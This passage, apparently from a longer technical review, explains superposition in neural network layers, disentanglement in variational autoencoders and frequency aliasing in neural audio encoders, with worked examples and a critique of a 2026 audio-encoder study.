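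For three directions in a plane, the bound is √(1/4) = 1/2, and directions 120 degrees apart reach it. The bound cannot always be reached. For five directions in a plane it is 0.61, but a regular pentagon, which spreads them as evenly as possible, has pairs whose overlap is 0.81 in absolute value.

When d is much larger than m, the bound approaches 1/√m, or about 0.04 for 512 dimensions. High-dimensional layers therefore have room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues cite a mathematical result that the number of directions with overlaps below a fixed threshold can grow exponentially with the dimension. But small overlaps can add up when many features are active at once. If 50 other features each have a value of 1 and an overlap of 0.04, the interference can reach 2 in the worst case, though it is typically closer to 0.3 if the signs of the overlaps are random.

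### The toy model of superposition

To find out what training does with a bottleneck, Elhage and colleagues built a small model in which they chose the features themselves. Each of the d feature values is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses these values to h = Wf and then tries to reconstruct them as

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The weights are tied, which means that the model uses the same matrix W to store and to read features. The bias b is a list of learned constants. It lets the model output the average value of a feature that it has dropped. A negative bias can also push small interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it, though this makes active features read slightly too low. Training minimizes the squared error weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ:

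L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)².

In one experiment, a model compressed 20 features into 5 dimensions, and each feature was 70% as important as the one before it. Without the ReLU, the model stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the rest at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As sparsity rose, less important features began to share dimensions, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The sharing gradually spread to the most important features.

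A smaller model with five features and two dimensions showed the same progression. With dense features, it stored only two, at right angles. At 80% sparsity, it stored four as two opposite pairs and left out the fifth. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five in a pentagon.

The ReLU matters because of its effect on inputs with one active feature, which make up most of the non-empty inputs when features are very sparse. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the loss is

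Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²,

where the sum covers all other features. The first term is the cost of representing feature i poorly. The second is the cost of interference, and it is zero whenever the overlap plus the bias is negative. Without the ReLU, any overlap would raise the loss, whether positive or negative. With it, opposite directions cost nothing until both features are active.

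#### Dropping features of equal importance

A model may drop features even when they all matter equally. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of model on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow models, some features were represented by directions of similar length, and the rest had directions of almost no length, though nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the width increased, the models represented more features, until they represented all of them. At every width, they represented more features than they had dimensions, so the models that dropped features were in superposition too.

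Guo and colleagues explain this by comparing the error from dropping a feature with the error from representing it. Dropping a feature adds the same error at any width. Representing it exposes it to interference from other features. They approximate the variance of this interference as the product of the number of active represented features, the average squared value of an active feature, and the average squared overlap from the Welch bound. If a layer with 100 dimensions represented all 10,000 features, this formula would give the interference a standard deviation of about 0.8, compared with an average value of 1 for an active feature. With 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 0.25.

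The width at which the model stops dropping features grows roughly as E log(d/E), where d is the total number of features and E is the average number active at once. For E = 50 and d = 10,000, this is about 265, up to a constant factor. Doubling d raises it to about 300, while doubling E raises it to about 460. The width a layer needs depends much more on how many features occur together than on how many exist. If some features occur more often than others, the model tends to represent the frequent ones first, and representing every feature takes a wider layer.

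### Two opposite features on one axis

The smallest case of sharing has two features and one dimension. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the layer holds h = f₁ − f₂, and the readout gives ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second:

| Feature values | h | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 4 | 4, 0 |
| 0, 2 | −2 | 0, 2 |
| 4, 2 | 2 | 2, 0 |
| 4, 4 | 0 | 0, 0 |

As with the three directions in a plane, a feature is recovered exactly only when it is active alone. No other decoder can correct the errors in the last two rows for arbitrary values, because the pairs (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 2) all give h = 2. Suppressing the second feature in the third row would also raise the decoded value of the first from 2 to 4, which complicates experiments that edit one feature at a time.

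Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often the features coincide. Take the two independent on-or-off features from the first section, each on with probability p. The layer could store one feature exactly and always guess the average for the other, for a total squared error of p(1 − p). If the features share the axis and a ReLU reads them, both readings are wrong by 1 when both features are on, so the total error is 2p². The best linear decoder for the shared axis has an R² of 0.5 for each feature, as the first section mentioned, which makes its total error p(1 − p) again:

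| Probability p | Drop one feature | Share, linear decoder | Share, ReLU decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With the ReLU, sharing a direction is better when p is below 1/3. Shi and colleagues put the threshold at 1/2 because the model they compare against outputs zero for the dropped feature instead of its average value. A linear decoder never benefits from sharing here, however rare the features are.

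The threshold depends on the features' relative importance. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much, dropping it costs 0.1 · p(1 − p) and sharing costs 1.1 · p², so sharing is better only when p is below about 8%. Elhage and colleagues trained models on features with continuous values over a grid of sparsities and importances, and found sharp boundaries between dropping the extra feature, sharing the axis and giving the extra feature the axis to itself.

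In a comment published with their paper, Tom McGrath reported that the two features' directions can also align instead of opposing each other. This can happen in a version of the model without a bias, when both features are important and not very sparse. The layer then holds only a multiple of the features' sum, which is loss in the sense of the first section.

### How the decoder changes the width required

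The decoder also affects how wide a layer must be. Shi and colleagues compare two kinds of decoder when at most k of d features are active. A single fixed linear map that recovers every such combination to within a set error needs a width that grows nearly as k² log d, a result they credit to Garg and colleagues. A decoder that searches for a sparse explanation of h needs a width of only about k log(d/k) if W has suitable properties, as certain random matrices do. For 5 active features out of 10,000, these formulas give about 230 and 38 dimensions, ignoring constant factors.

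The search usually selects the list of feature values that satisfies Wf = h and has the smallest sum of absolute values. In the three-direction example, if the true feature values are 4, 0, 0, every list that satisfies the equation has the form 4 + t, t, t. The sum is smallest at t = 0, so the search finds the right answer. But if the true values are 4, 2, 0, it returns 2, 0, −2, whose absolute values sum to 4 instead of 6. Restricting the search to non-negative values recovers 4, 2, 0.

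Researchers and networks use different decoders. The next layer of a network usually applies a linear map and a simple non-linear function, which is not enough to run a general search in one step. A researcher's decoder may therefore recover features that the next layer can't recover accurately.

### Feature capacity

Between dropping a feature and giving it a whole dimension, a layer can give it part of one. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

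Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature has a capacity of 0. Each feature in an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For three directions at 120 degrees it is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and for a pentagon it is 2/5.

The capacities of all features can't add up to more than m. Three features with capacity 2/3 each use up both dimensions of the plane, as do five with 2/5 each. Training tends to allocate capacity where it lowers the loss most. At the optimum, a small increase in capacity lowers the loss at the same rate, λ, for every feature that has only part of a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if its rate is still above λ just before its capacity reaches 1, and none if its rate is below λ even at zero capacity.

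Sharing also requires diminishing returns to capacity. If each addition to a feature's capacity is worth more than the last, giving a whole dimension to one feature is better than splitting it between two, so each feature gets either a full dimension or none.

Scherlis and colleagues worked out when features share dimensions in a model that has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs with too few units. The answer depends on the kurtosis of the inputs, which is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power. Kurtosis is high when an input is usually near zero but occasionally large. Up to a kurtosis of 3, the value for a normal distribution, each feature gets either a full dimension or none. Above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions.

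Sparsity raises kurtosis. If an input is nonzero with probability p, and uniformly distributed around zero when it is nonzero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), so features can share directions once p falls below 60%. When p is 20%, the most important of the features that share can be up to 4 times as important as the least important. When p is 2%, it can be up to about 44 times as important.

The objective also affects which features interfere with each other. In this model, all the features that share directions belong to one large group, and any two of them may overlap. In Elhage and colleagues' model, the features often split into small groups at right angles to each other, such as triangles or pairs pointing in opposite directions. Rotating the axes can put one of these pairs on a single unit, which then responds to only two features. With one large group, units respond to many features under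 any rotation, which makes the layer harder to interpret.

Capacity describes only the features' directions, not whether a decoder can recover the features. Two features with opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each no matter how often they are active together, even though that frequency determines the ReLU decoder's accuracy.

### Measuring superposition in trained networks

Capacity is easy to calculate in a toy model because W is known. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that it can't be measured exactly in real models, because that requires knowing the true features. The packing degree that Shi and colleagues propose has the same problem. It is the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can recover to a chosen accuracy, divided by m. For two rare features on one axis, it is 2 with a ReLU decoder but 0 with a linear decoder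 if the required R² is above 0.5.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the features instead. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations as a sum of many learned directions, with a penalty that keeps most of them inactive on any given input. They add up how strongly each direction is active over many inputs and divide by the total for all directions, which gives each direction a share pᵢ. The effective number of features is then

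F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ),

and the measure of superposition is ψ = F/N, where N is the number of units. Four directions with equal shares give F = 4, so in a layer with two units ψ is 2. If one direction has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F falls to about 2.6 and ψ to 1.3.

In a test of the measure on 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 units, estimates from the sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the toy models' own weights. This correlation validates the estimation step, but it does not independently confirm that the entropy formula is the right definition, because the reference value uses the same formula.

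The measure behaved differently from a count of polysemantic units. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced F by up to half in small networks, although earlier work had found that it makes units more polysemantic by spreading each feature over several of them. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the redundant copies leave room for fewer features. In networks that reverse or sort short sequences, narrowing the layer never raised ψ above 1. Accuracy collapsed instead, probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input.

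The absolute values of F are less reliable. In a test with 64 units, F levelled off as the autoencoder grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but it kept rising under a weak penalty because the autoencoder split single features into several. For one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the paper's text gives 5,600 effective features and a figure caption gives 10,000. The layer has 512 dimensions, so that is about 11 or 20 features per dimension. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks measured with identical settings instead of treating F as a literal count.

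Even comparisons made with the method assume that features are directions, that each learned direction corresponds to one feature of the network, that stronger activation means greater importance, and that features carry independent information. Real networks violate all of these assumptions to some degree.

Features can also overlap when ψ is below 1. For example, three directions in a plane with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 must overlap, but they give F = 1.9 and ψ = 0.95. In convolutional layers, the method treats the channels at each position as a separate sample. It can therefore detect features that share channels, but not frequencies that a stride has already merged.

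### Storing features and computing with them

A layer usually has to compute new features as well as preserve old ones. For example, it may need to compute the AND of two on-or-off features, which is on only when both features are on. Shi and colleagues report that computing features can require a far wider layer than storing them.

If only a few features are active at once, a layer can store n on-or-off features in a number of dimensions proportional to log n. Adler and Shavit (2024) considered a network design that must be able to compute any ordered list of n ANDs, given the right parameters. Each ordering needs different parameters, so the parameters must hold about n log n bits. A layer with m inputs and m outputs has m² weights. If the number of layers and the precision of each weight are fixed, m must grow at least as fast as √(n log n). Ignoring constant factors, a million features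 need about 14 dimensions for storage and about 3,700 for computation. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit.

The limit applies to a design that must handle any list, so a network for one fixed task can be narrower. Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a single layer that computes the AND of every pair of d inputs. Each unit adds up a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only when at least two of its inputs are on. Averaging the units connected to both inputs of a pair gives an estimate of their AND. Other active inputs can distort the estimate, but this is rare when few inputs are on at once.

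If each input has its own unit in the layer before, the required width grows only as the eighth power of log d, where d is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, that power is still about 25 billion, so the result has little bearing on layers of realistic size. If the inputs are in superposition, the width grows roughly as √d.

These constructions don't show that training finds such solutions, but Elhage and colleagues trained a small network that computed the absolute values of more features than it had hidden units. Later experiments, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, had mixed results. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden units to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It had a lower error than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that units were sharing the computation.

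Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the architecture had added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixture. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained on the unmixed target with squared error, the network again computed half the features and dropped the others. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network spread each feature over 5 to 7 units and computed all 100 with similar accuracy. Squared error is enough to make features share directions in the toy model of storage, but it did not make them share computation in this task.

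A successful probe for a computed feature is also weak evidence that the network uses that feature. Hänni and colleagues showed that a linear map can read the AND of any two features from a suitable random layer, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. To show that a trained network relies on such a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and measure the downstream effect.

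## When compression separates factors instead of mixing them

Compression can separate factors instead of entangling them. If a network can pass on only a limited amount of information, giving each factor its own coordinate may be the most efficient way to use that capacity. The main evidence comes from variational autoencoders (VAEs), a kind of encoder-decoder network. When training limits the information in the latent, a VAE sometimes learns one coordinate for an object's position, another for its size and another for its rotation.

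### The β-VAE objective

For an input x, the encoder of a VAE outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each latent coordinate. The network then computes zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder reconstructs x from z. The β-VAE, a variant from 2017, maximizes

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures reconstruction as the log probability that the decoder assigns to the original input, averaged over the noise. In the second term, q(z|x) is the distribution of z for this particular input, and p(z) is the prior, a fixed distribution in which every coordinate is an independent standard normal. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z). The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence, and β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE.

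Since the noise in each coordinate is independent, the divergence is a sum over coordinates:

½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − log σᵢ² − 1).

A coordinate with μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1 for every input has zero KL penalty, but it carries only noise. It can carry information only if its mean varies between inputs or its noise shrinks, and either change raises the penalty. If σᵢ is 0.1 and μᵢ² averages 0.99, the average penalty is log 10, or about 2.3 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Each further decimal digit of precision adds about 2.3 nats.

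### Factors that enter one at a time

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, treat the latent coordinates as noisy channels with a limited total capacity. Noise makes the decoder confuse inputs whose latents are close together. Confusing inputs that look alike does less harm, so training tends to place them near each other. One experiment used images of a blurry spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. With β = 1, the network spread the two factors over four coordinates, and a small change to a coordinate sometimes made the spot jump. With β = 150, it used two coordinates and the spot moved smoothly.

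Limited capacity also forces a choice between factors. At first, the network gains most by encoding whichever factor reduces the reconstruction error most. Extra precision on that factor eventually brings smaller gains than a rough value for the next one. Burgess and colleagues tested this on dSprites, a set of images of simple white shapes. They gave a decoder the true factors, each with its own learned scale and noise, and replaced the β term with a penalty on the difference between the divergence and a target C. As C rose from 0.5 to 25 nats, the factors appeared in the reconstructions one after another:

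| Capacity in nats | Factors visible in the reconstructions |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | position |
| 7.3 | position, scale |
| 15.4 | position, scale, shape |
| 23.8 | position, scale, shape, rotation |

This explains the order in which factors enter, but not why they stay separate, because the experiment supplied them already separated. A full β-VAE trained with the same rising target learned separate coordinates for position, size, shape, rotation and colour on a coloured version of dSprites. The evidence is images in which one coordinate changes at a time, with no numerical score. The β-VAE's encoder had four convolutional layers with a stride of 2, so strided layers do not necessarily prevent separation in the latent.

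Keeping similar inputs close together cannot explain the choice of axes either, since rotating the latent space leaves all distances unchanged. Burgess and colleagues suspected that the independent noise in each coordinate was responsible.

### How independent noise chooses the axes

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, analyzed this suspicion mathematically. The standard normal prior is the same in every direction, so if the noise could have any covariance, rotating the latent space and undoing the rotation in the decoder would leave the objective unchanged. VAEs normally use a diagonal covariance, meaning independent noise in each coordinate. This is mainly because it is easier to compute, but it also breaks the rotational symmetry.

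Suppose a unit change in factor a changes the output four times as much as a unit change in factor b, and in a perpendicular direction. If each factor has its own coordinate, noise adds an expected squared error of 16σ₁² + σ₂². When both coordinates are precise, the divergence limits how small the product σ₁σ₂ can be. If the product is 0.01, the error is lowest at σ₁ = 0.05 and σ₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.08. If the coordinates instead hold (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, both affect the output equally, so the error is 8.5σ₁² + 8.5σ₂², and its minimum for the same product is 0.17. The rotated representation contains the same factors, but it can't encode factor a with more precision than factor b.

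In general, the lowest error depends on the product of the lengths of the decoder's columns, where column i is the change in output per unit change in coordinate i. Rotating the coordinates can change these lengths but not the volume the columns span. The product is never less than this volume and equals it only when the columns are at right angles, so that is when the product is smallest. For a non-linear decoder, the same argument applies to its Jacobian, the matrix of these rates of change at a given point. For a linear decoder, it gives the principal directions, which are the perpendicular directions of greatest variation that principal component analysis (PCA) finds.

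The theorem assumes that every coordinate is either precise or almost pure noise. In Rolínek and colleagues' experiments, the simplified divergence that follows from this assumption stayed within 3% of the true one for more than 90% of training. The argument also provides no basis for preferring one set of axes if the factors affect the output equally, because rotating the axes would then leave the error in the example unchanged.

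To test the explanation, they trained a β-VAE that kept the penalty on information but allowed noise with any covariance instead of requiring independent noise. On dSprites, its disentanglement score was 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the usual β-VAE and 0.09 for an autoencoder without noise or a penalty. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when each factor depends mainly on one coordinate. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, found a similar effect when they replaced the independent noise with a more flexible distribution. On 3DShapes, a set of computer-generated scenes, this change lowered a different disentanglement score from 0.53 to 0.18, averaged over ten runs. In both studies, compression alone did little to separate the factors. The penalty limits precision, and independent noise then determines which axes use it best.

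Principal directions do not always match the factors' directions. Suppose factor a moves a two-dimensional output along (1, 0) and factor b moves it along (1, 1), with equal variance. The factors' directions are at 0 and 45 degrees, but the principal directions are at about 32 and 122 degrees, so a network that finds the principal directions still mixes a and b.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no unsupervised method can recover the factors of arbitrary data. If there are at least two independent factors, with a joint density p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d), then infinitely many invertible functions f leave this distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every factor almost everywhere.

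The proof constructs such a function in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which gives independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the result with a matrix that has no zero entries. Independent standard normals remain independent standard normals after any rotation.
4. Reverse the first two steps.

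Two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 can be mixed by converting them to Gaussian variables, applying the rotation above (the sum and difference, each divided by √2), and converting back. This leaves (0.5, 0.5) where it is but sends (0.9, 0.5) to about (0.82, 0.82), so changing only the first factor changes both outputs. Over many inputs, however, the outputs are still independent and evenly spread.

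A decoder that first applies the inverse of f and then generates the data as before will produce the same distribution of inputs. However much data it has, a method that sees only the inputs can't tell whether z or f(z) is the true set of factors, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. Locatello and colleagues conclude that separation requires assumptions about both the model and the data, not that it is impossible in practice. The theorem is compatible with the result on VAEs. Independent noise makes training favour some solutions over others that fit equally well, but whether the favoured solution contains the true factors depends on the data.

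Simon and colleagues proposed assuming that the factors affect the data in perpendicular directions at every point. If the model also meets some further smoothness conditions, the factors are independent, and at most one is normally distributed, the data determine the factors up to their order and the scale on which each is measured. Only one factor can be normal because two normal factors with equally strong, perpendicular effects could be rotated without any detectable change in the data.

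They trained 720 invertible networks on synthetic data that satisfied these conditions. Networks without a penalty for non-perpendicular effects fit the data well but failed to recover the factors, while those with the penalty often came close.

### What 12,000 trained models showed

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six VAE-based methods on seven image datasets. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength. The seed determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. The seed mattered enough that a model with a poor penalty strength often scored higher than one with a good penalty strength.

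Neither the reconstruction error nor the divergence reliably identified the good runs, so they were also hard to find without labels. When the researchers chose the method and setting with the best score on one seed and reused them on another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and score. On a different dataset, the rate fell to 59.3%, not far above chance.

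Most of the methods were designed to make the coordinates statistically independent. They generally succeeded for the noisy values z, but researchers usually use the means μ as the representation. The means became more dependent on each other as the penalty grew, except in one method, which directly penalizes correlations between them. All models had ten latent coordinates and the same architecture, so the study did not test wider networks or other architectures.

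### Restricting each coordinate to a few values

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) restricts each latent coordinate to one of ten learned values. Each coordinate has its own list of values, so the possible latents form a grid. Training also uses strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

The grid rules out some mixtures. If a and b are digits from 0 to 9, each fits into a coordinate with ten values, but their sum and difference don't, because each takes 19 values. A network could still mix the digits by assigning the 100 pairs to the 100 grid points in any order. Weight decay may discourage this by favouring simpler assignments.

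The main score, modularity, is 1 if each coordinate carries information about only one factor. Averaged over four image datasets, it was 0.76 for the quantized autoencoder, 0.59 for β-VAE and 0.40 for an ordinary autoencoder. Without weight decay, the quantized autoencoder scored 0.63. Hsu and colleagues say they do not understand why the method works so well. They also note that the benchmarks may favour it, because the factors in these datasets take discrete values, as its latents do.

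### Correlated factors

Real factors are often correlated, as altitude and temperature are, and a penalty that makes coordinates independent would then push the representation away from the true factors. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) suggests that correlation is a smaller obstacle than missing combinations of factor values. In its theoretical model, which penalizes large activations, the best representation gives each factor its own units if the factors' extreme values occur in every combination, even if some combinations are rare.

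Simon and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that the data determine even correlated factors if the factors' effects are perpendicular and every combination of their values can occur. Their example is the position of a ball on a rectangular field. Horizontal and vertical position can take any combination of values, but distance and angle from the centre can't, because the field extends further in some directions than in others. On a round field, the same condition would seem to favour distance and angle.

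*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) tested a method that doesn't require independence. It encourages latents that still give valid images when the network recombines their parts. When one, two or three pairs of factors in 3DShapes were mildly correlated, one disentanglement score fell from 0.84 to about 0.80. That drop is smaller than the variation between the three training runs without correlation.

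### Classifiers compress each class

Labels are another way to specify what a network should separate. As activations pass through a trained classifier, examples of the same class tend to move closer together while the classes move apart. In linear networks, under certain conditions on the inputs and weights, each layer shrinks the variation within a class by a roughly constant factor and increases the separation between classes by a roughly constant amount. Experiments on non-linear networks show a similar pattern.

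This separates the labels, but not the factors inside a class. Suppose a is 4 for cats and −4 for dogs, b is the animal's pose, and two units hold a + b and a − b. If each layer halves the contribution of b, the units hold a + b/32 and a − b/32 after five layers. Either unit now gives the class almost exactly. The pose can still be recovered from their difference, but only if the values are precise, as with the nearly parallel directions in the first section. If a third factor, such as lighting, shrinks along with pose, pose and lighting stay as mixed with each other as before.

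Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how many directions a layer's activations use substantially. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, this number was close to zero for most layers. This shows strong compression, but not which factors survive or whether they have separate directions.

### What decides the outcome

β-VAEs and narrow layers limit different things. A β-VAE limits the precision of its coordinates, while a narrow layer limits their number. The models in the large study had ten coordinates, enough for the five factors of dSprites, and Hsu and colleagues used twice as many coordinates as factors. No factor had to share. The toy model in the previous section had only 5 dimensions for 20 features, so it could not give every feature its own axis under any kind of noise.

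When there are enough coordinates, whether compression separates the factors depends on what favors one set of axes over another. Independent noise can favor the factors' axes if the factors have perpendicular effects of different strengths, and a grid can if the factors take few values. An ordinary autoencoder has neither noise nor a grid, so reconstruction alone does not favor the original axes over rotated ones. The objective in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) has separate terms for how much information passes through the latent and how the coordinates divide it.

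The data must also match the preferred axes, which is easier when the factors are independent or at least occur in all combinations. Labels can replace some of these assumptions, but only for the factors they describe. Even under good conditions, separating some factors can mean losing others. Below 5 nats, the dSprites model kept horizontal and vertical position apart, but its output contained no information about scale, shape or rotation.

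## Two limits measured in audio encoders

Audio encoders face a more severe version of this problem than the small-image VAEs in the previous section, because they may reduce the tens of thousands of samples in a second of sound to fewer than a hundred latent time steps. In July 2026, Cosme-Clifford published a study of three such encoders: EnCodec, DAC (the Descript Audio Codec) and Stable Audio. Cosme-Clifford claims that downsampling irreversibly merges some frequencies, and that the latent channels respond too broadly to isolate the others. The frequencies do fold onto one another as predicted, but the evidence that this loses information is much weaker, and a central figure on the breadth of the channels does not follow from the study's own tables.

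EnCodec and DAC are codecs, systems that compress audio and then reconstruct it. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) introduced EnCodec, and *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN* (Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAC. Stable Audio generates sound from text by producing latents and decoding them. The study used the version described in *Stable Audio Open* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2024).

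### Why pitch and timbre depend on narrow components

A string that vibrates 200 times a second also vibrates at 400, 600, 800 Hz and so on. Each of these harmonics is a narrow component, a wave with nearly all its energy close to one frequency. Listeners normally hear a pitch that matches the lowest harmonic, the fundamental, whose frequency also equals the spacing between harmonics. Timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute playing the same note, depends largely on the harmonics' relative strengths.

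To raise the pitch by 10% and keep the timbre roughly the same, an editor has to move the components to 220, 440, 660 and 880 Hz while preserving their relative strengths. This is difficult if the representation merges two harmonics or ties them together so that one cannot change without the other. Cosme-Clifford therefore tests access to the components instead of looking for a channel that tracks pitch. This approach suits sustained notes better than drum hits or noise, which spread their energy over wide frequency ranges.

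### How total stride sets the latent rate

DAC's four strides of 2, 4, 8 and 8 multiply to 512, so its latent has 44,100/512 = 86.13 time steps per second. The same calculation for all three encoders gives:

| Encoder | Input | Strides | Total stride | Latent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 48,000 Hz, stereo | 2, 4, 5, 8 | 320 | 150 Hz |
| DAC | 44,100 Hz, mono | 2, 4, 8, 8 | 512 | 86.13 Hz |
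| Stable Audio | 44,100 Hz, stereo | 2, 4, 4, 8, 8 | 2,048 | 21.53 Hz |

One DAC channel can hold frequencies up to 43 Hz without folding, well below middle C at about 262 Hz. A low-pass filter strong enough to prevent all folding would remove nearly all speech and music, so the blur that helped image classifiers does not solve the problem here. An encoder with such a slow latent must either let higher frequencies fold or convert them into something that changes slowly, such as the loudness of a frequency band.

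### Alias classes and the collapse rate

Cosme-Clifford sorts a signal's components into alias classes by the remainder when each component's frequency is divided by the latent rate. If n components fall into q classes, where q is smaller than n, then by the pigeonhole principle at least two components share a class. Cosme-Clifford concludes that the encoder can represent at most q of the components distinctly, and defines the collapse rate as (n − q)/n.

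Take EnCodec's latent rate of 150 Hz and the first six harmonics of a 100 Hz note:

| Harmonic | Remainder after division by 150 |
|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 100 Hz |
| 200 Hz | 50 Hz |
| 300 Hz | 0 Hz |
| 400 Hz | 100 Hz |
| 500 Hz | 50 Hz |
| 600 Hz | 0 Hz |

Six components fall into three classes, so the collapse rate is 0.5. The remainders repeat because the fundamental is exactly 2/3 of the latent rate. If the ratio of the fundamental to the latent rate is a fraction with denominator r in lowest terms, any number of harmonics will occupy at most r classes. No two harmonics share a class when the ratio is irrational.

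To test the prediction, Cosme-Clifford generated 643 synthetic signals with known component frequencies, passed them through each encoder and calculated the spectrum of every latent channel. A peak-detection procedure then counted the components that had their own latent frequency.

| Encoder | Predicted collapse rate | Observed collapse rate | Correlation across signals | Energy near predicted frequencies |
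|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 0.311 | 0.349 | 0.990 | 64% |
| DAC | 0.280 | 0.312 | 0.991 | 58% |
| Stable Audio | 0.286 | 0.320 | 0.989 | 45% |

The observed collapse is slightly greater than predicted, which the study attributes to spectral leakage, the spreading of a peak into neighbouring frequencies. The last column shows how much the linear account leaves out. The encoders' non-linear functions create frequencies that the input didn't contain, and in Stable Audio more than half of the latent energy lies away from the predicted frequencies.

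#### Reflection

The definition of an alias class omits reflection. Latent channels hold real numbers, so within one channel a 100 Hz wave sampled 150 times a second looks the same as a 50 Hz wave, just as the 300 Hz and 200 Hz tones did in the section on striding. The six harmonics therefore occupy two latent frequencies, 50 Hz and 0 Hz, and the collapse rate in the example should be 0.67. The same study does include reflection when it folds frequencies in its analysis of channel breadth.

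The published averages suggest that the calculations may have included reflection after all. In 343 of the 643 signals, the fundamental was set to a simple fraction of the latent rate, such as 1/2, 2/5 or 7/20. Their average collapse rate is 0.30 under the written definition and 0.50 with reflection, so they contribute 0.16 or 0.26, respectively, to the mean over all 643 signals. The reported predictions of 0.28 to 0.31 are easier to reach from 0.26, because most of the other signals were not designed to have exact coincidences.

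### Why a shared latent frequency is not a lost component

The proof of the limit assumes that two components are indistinguishable if and only if they have the same latent frequency. This is nearly true in a single channel, but a latent has many channels, and two components at the same latent frequency can produce different patterns across them.

Suppose the 100 Hz and 400 Hz harmonics above are in phase, with strengths a and b. If one channel holds a + b and another holds a + 0.5b, both peak at the same frequency, so the collapse measure counts a merger even though a and b can be recovered from the two channels. As with the folded channels in the section on striding, a linear encoder loses components in the same class only if their patterns across the channels are linearly dependent.

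#### Counting numbers per second

Whether the encoders have enough channels for this depends partly on the size of their latents. *EnCodecMAE* (2023) reports 128 channels for the latent of the 24 kHz EnCodec, and Défossez and colleagues use the same architecture at 48 kHz. Kumar and colleagues report 1,024 dimensions for DAC, and Evans and colleagues report 64 for Stable Audio.

| Encoder | Input samples per second | Latent numbers per second | Ratio |
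|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 96,000 | 128 × 150 = 19,200 | 5 to 1 |
| DAC | 44,100 | 1,024 × 86.13 = 88,200 | 1 to 2 |
| Stable Audio | 88,200 | 64 × 21.53 = 1,378 | 64 to 1 |

DAC's latent holds twice as many numbers as its input, so its stride of 512 doesn't by itself force any loss. The trained encoder may still lose information because its channels may have dependent patterns, but the pigeonhole argument is not evidence that they do.

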